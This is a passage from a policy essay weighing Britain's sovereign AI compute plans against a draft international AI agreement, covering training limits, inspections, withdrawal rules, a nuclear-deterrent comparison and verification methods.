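The middle row could matter to Cosine, whose chip time for Lumen Sovereign amounts to about 7 × 10²³ operations. After the agreement came into force, Cosine could legally train a new model of that size from scratch if it had approval. But if it extended an existing model, as its "upcycling" plan suggests, it would use about seven times the computation allowed for older models. Cosine would avoid the problem by finishing before the agreement took effect, but it might not be able to train a successor.

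A milder agreement would affect Britain much less. If oversight began at 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the former American order, Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half of uninterrupted training to reach it, and the planned supercomputer would need 87 days.

Under MIRI's draft, several people besides British ministers could stop these machines:

- American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations in writing, and either could refuse.
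- The agreement's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities.
- If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, including any that were running hospital services.
- If the United States and China agreed that Britain had broken the rules, they could require it to give up the hardware. The draft also allows for a remote off switch in the chips, which the two countries could use when they could not verify compliance.

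Neither machine would then be sovereign compute, and Britain would depend heavily on the United States. An American veto could protect a British computer from a pause that only China supported, but nothing in the draft would protect it if the two countries acted together.

Britain could not keep the machines by leaving, either. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this rule, because a country that left with its chips could start racing to develop AI the next day. But the rule would take away Britain's fallback when it had fallen out with the other members and most needed one. Britain should ask for an exception for a fixed number of chips that can run models but are badly suited to training them.

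The inspections would also cover very secret sites such as the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads and uses supercomputers to simulate explosions instead of carrying out nuclear tests. The draft allows lighter inspections and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites, but ministers would still have to let somebody confirm to other countries, including China, that these computers were not training AI.

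### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the best historical evidence that capability can give a country influence. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but Congress ended the cooperation by law in 1946. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear technology again. Britain's bomb was one reason, and another was that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made Washington keener on help from its allies. In 1963 Britain joined the two superpowers in negotiating a partial ban on nuclear tests.

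Britain's deterrent also shows that independence can be partial. A prime minister can order a launch without American permission, and Britain builds the warheads itself. But the Trident missiles come from a stock shared with the US Navy, which maintains them in Georgia. If the United States withdrew its support, the missiles already on the submarines would still work, but Britain would gradually lose the ability to maintain them. Britain would be in a similar position if it kept a copy of an American model on British machines and held the key.

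Frontier AI differs from the nuclear deterrent in how much capability a country needs. One submarine can deter a country that has a hundred times as many warheads, because even a few explosions would be intolerable. A model much weaker than the leading ones has no comparable deterrent effect. Models also fall behind within months, whereas the missiles stay useful for decades.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide to Britain's place in an AI agreement. It allows five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including Britain, to keep them for now, although they have promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear power. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would hold the privileged position, and Britain would be among the countries that receive peaceful technology in exchange for restraint. Britain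 would also face more intrusive inspections than it does under the nuclear treaty, where it admits international inspectors to civilian sites voluntarily and doesn't have to show them its weapons.

Scher gives other reasons for caution. Private companies own most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. A nuclear power station is easy to tell apart from a bomb, but the same chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. Far more money is also at stake than with the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and affected a market worth about $10 billion. Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when Scher spoke in August 2025.

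Forethought suggests that middle powers keep their nuclear deterrents as leverage over AI. A more extreme proposal, for a later stage, would give allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States broke a promise to share its models. It is hard to see how Britain could make that threat credible with missiles that the US Navy maintains.

### Policies that serve both aims

Reserving British compute for running and testing models is the easiest policy to reconcile with an agreement. The government could build the emergency fallback so that it was visibly bad at training. Since only training needs fast links across the whole machine, the operator could put fast connections within groups of 64 chips and slow ones between the groups. Each group could hold four copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. A single group working alone, with chips like those in Isambard-AI, would need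 about 15 months to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

This design has drawbacks. Researchers could not use the whole fallback for large training runs in normal times, so the government would recover less of its cost. Developers may get better at training over slow connections, and inspectors would then need other checks. The agreement would also have to allow several sites, whereas MIRI's draft encourages states to gather their chips in a few places that are easy to monitor.

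Isambard-AI could also help to develop those checks, which are still at an early stage. In one method, the operator declares every job and inspectors rerun a random sample elsewhere to see whether the results match. If 5% of the declared jobs were false and rerunning a false job always exposed it, 50 reruns would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. In trials, British engineers could make false declarations and invite American and Chinese experts to try to detect them. The trials would reveal no frontier developer's secrets and would give Britain practical experience that few other countries have.

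AISI's testing would also be compatible with the agreement, because the draft lets its technical body exempt safety evaluations. A guaranteed share of British compute for AISI would therefore be useful whether the agreement succeeded or failed.

### Policies that force a choice

National capability and international limits conflict most clearly over frontier training. A consortium model would be illegal under MIRI's limits, and Britain would have spent £4.9 billion on its share of a machine that could only run older models. Even a milder treaty might pause the project. Liz Kendall's rejection of a pause was at least consistent with wanting British frontier models. A government that wants both the models and the power to halt them should require every funding contract to say that training stops, without compensation, if Britain joins an agreement that forbids it. Some partners would refuse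 to invest on those terms, so ministers would have to decide early which aim mattered more to them.

Chip design is a less obvious conflict. The draft restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, because they make training cheaper and easier to hide. The British government has just promised £146.8 million to companies that design them. Some of those chips are meant only for running models, so a negotiator could ask for an exemption, but running models more cheaply also helps AI agents do research. Without an exemption, Britain would have to give up one of its few strengths in the AI industry.

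Hosting American frontier clusters would let ministers physically stop a leading developer's training run, which they cannot do today. The gigawatt AI Growth Zone that the government wants would be large enough for a frontier training run of the size extrapolated for late 2026. But a cluster there would also speed up the race while it ran, and ministers would be reluctant to lose the jobs and tax revenue it brought. Developers might avoid Britain if they expected ministers to halt their runs, so the government would have to settle the conditions for a halt before anyone started building.

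Publishing a model's weights is the hardest choice to undo. A British open-weight model would give every hospital a lasting fallback, but it couldn't be withdrawn if testers later found it dangerous. Ministers could limit the risk by funding open releases only of models clearly weaker than those already public. Such models would still be useful for Welsh-language services or medical records.

The government has some time to wait, because the planned supercomputer is due in 2030, more than two years after Britain hosts the G20 leaders in November 2027. It could first order the chips for running and testing models, and make the fast network that joins them for large training runs a separate option in the contract. It could decide whether to buy the network once it knew what other countries were willing to sign.
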